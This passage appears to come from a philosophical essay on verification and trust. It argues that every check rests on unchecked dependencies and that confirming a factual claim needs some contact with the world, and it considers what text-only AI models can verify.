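Most checks depend on something that nobody checks at the time. A potassium reading of 6.4 is good evidence only if the analyser works. Technicians test the analyser with a solution whose concentration they take from the label. The manufacturer determined that concentration by comparing the solution with a reference material, whose value it took from a certificate. Similarly, anyone who accepts a proof checked by Lean relies on the people who wrote Lean's kernel and on the chip that ran it.

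As with testimony, nobody can personally check everything behind a result. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should earn trust by demonstrating competence and by making it possible to show that they are wrong, with records of where their information came from. Readers would still depend on others, but such records let them investigate a step they doubt.

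Reynolds gives an example that casts doubt on the idea that checking must end with something that needs no support, such as direct observation. An inspector looks at a platform and judges that it is level. A calibrated instrument shows a slope outside the permitted range, and technicians report that the instrument is working normally. Most people would trust the instrument here, although somebody had to look at its display. Neither eyesight nor instruments always take priority. How much weight each deserves depends on how reliable it has been and how often the other has exposed its mistakes.

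Agreement between instruments and observation counts as evidence because the two could have conflicted. This is true even though the process is somewhat circular, since people trust instruments partly because they agree with observation, and also use instruments to correct their observations. Sixty paraphrases of one encyclopedia article also agree, but that adds little evidence because they would almost certainly agree even if the article were wrong.

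How thoroughly to check a claim depends on how much harm a mistake could do. One atlas is enough to check the height of a mountain for a pub quiz. A doctor who sees a potassium level of 6.4 in a patient with no symptoms may order another blood sample, because it could be harmful to leave a dangerous level untreated or to treat a healthy patient for it.

A proof checker can verify a mathematical theorem without perceiving or acting on anything the theorem describes, so the sceptical argument is wrong to assume that verification always requires perception and action. Some factual errors can also be found from text alone. If a hospital note written in 2020 gives a patient's year of birth as 1950 and her age as 40, a text-only model can work out that at least one of them is wrong. To find out which, somebody has to ask the patient or find her birth certificate, which is based on information from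 people who were present when she was born.

The seeds are a harder case, because Valsorda confirmed a fact about 1997 without finding the computer or anyone who correctly remembered using it. But the published seeds are a trace of what happened, because the standard would contain different numbers if the computer had started the generator one second later. The computer made contact with the world when it read its clock, and the calculation connected the surviving numbers to that moment.

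The same seems true of factual claims generally. Evidence for them has to lead back to a person, an instrument or an object that the facts affected. If nobody wrote down what Simón Bolívar ate for breakfast on his tenth birthday, and no other trace survives, neither a historian nor a model with a camera and a robot body can verify a claim about it.

This supports part of the sceptic's premise, since confirming a factual claim requires contact with the world at some point, though the checker need not have had that contact. How recent the contact must be depends on the claim. A clock reading from 1997 is enough for the seeds, but a potassium level requires a blood sample taken today. A model that reads the new result from the laboratory's system relies on a technician who handled the sample, as does a doctor who reads it on a screen.
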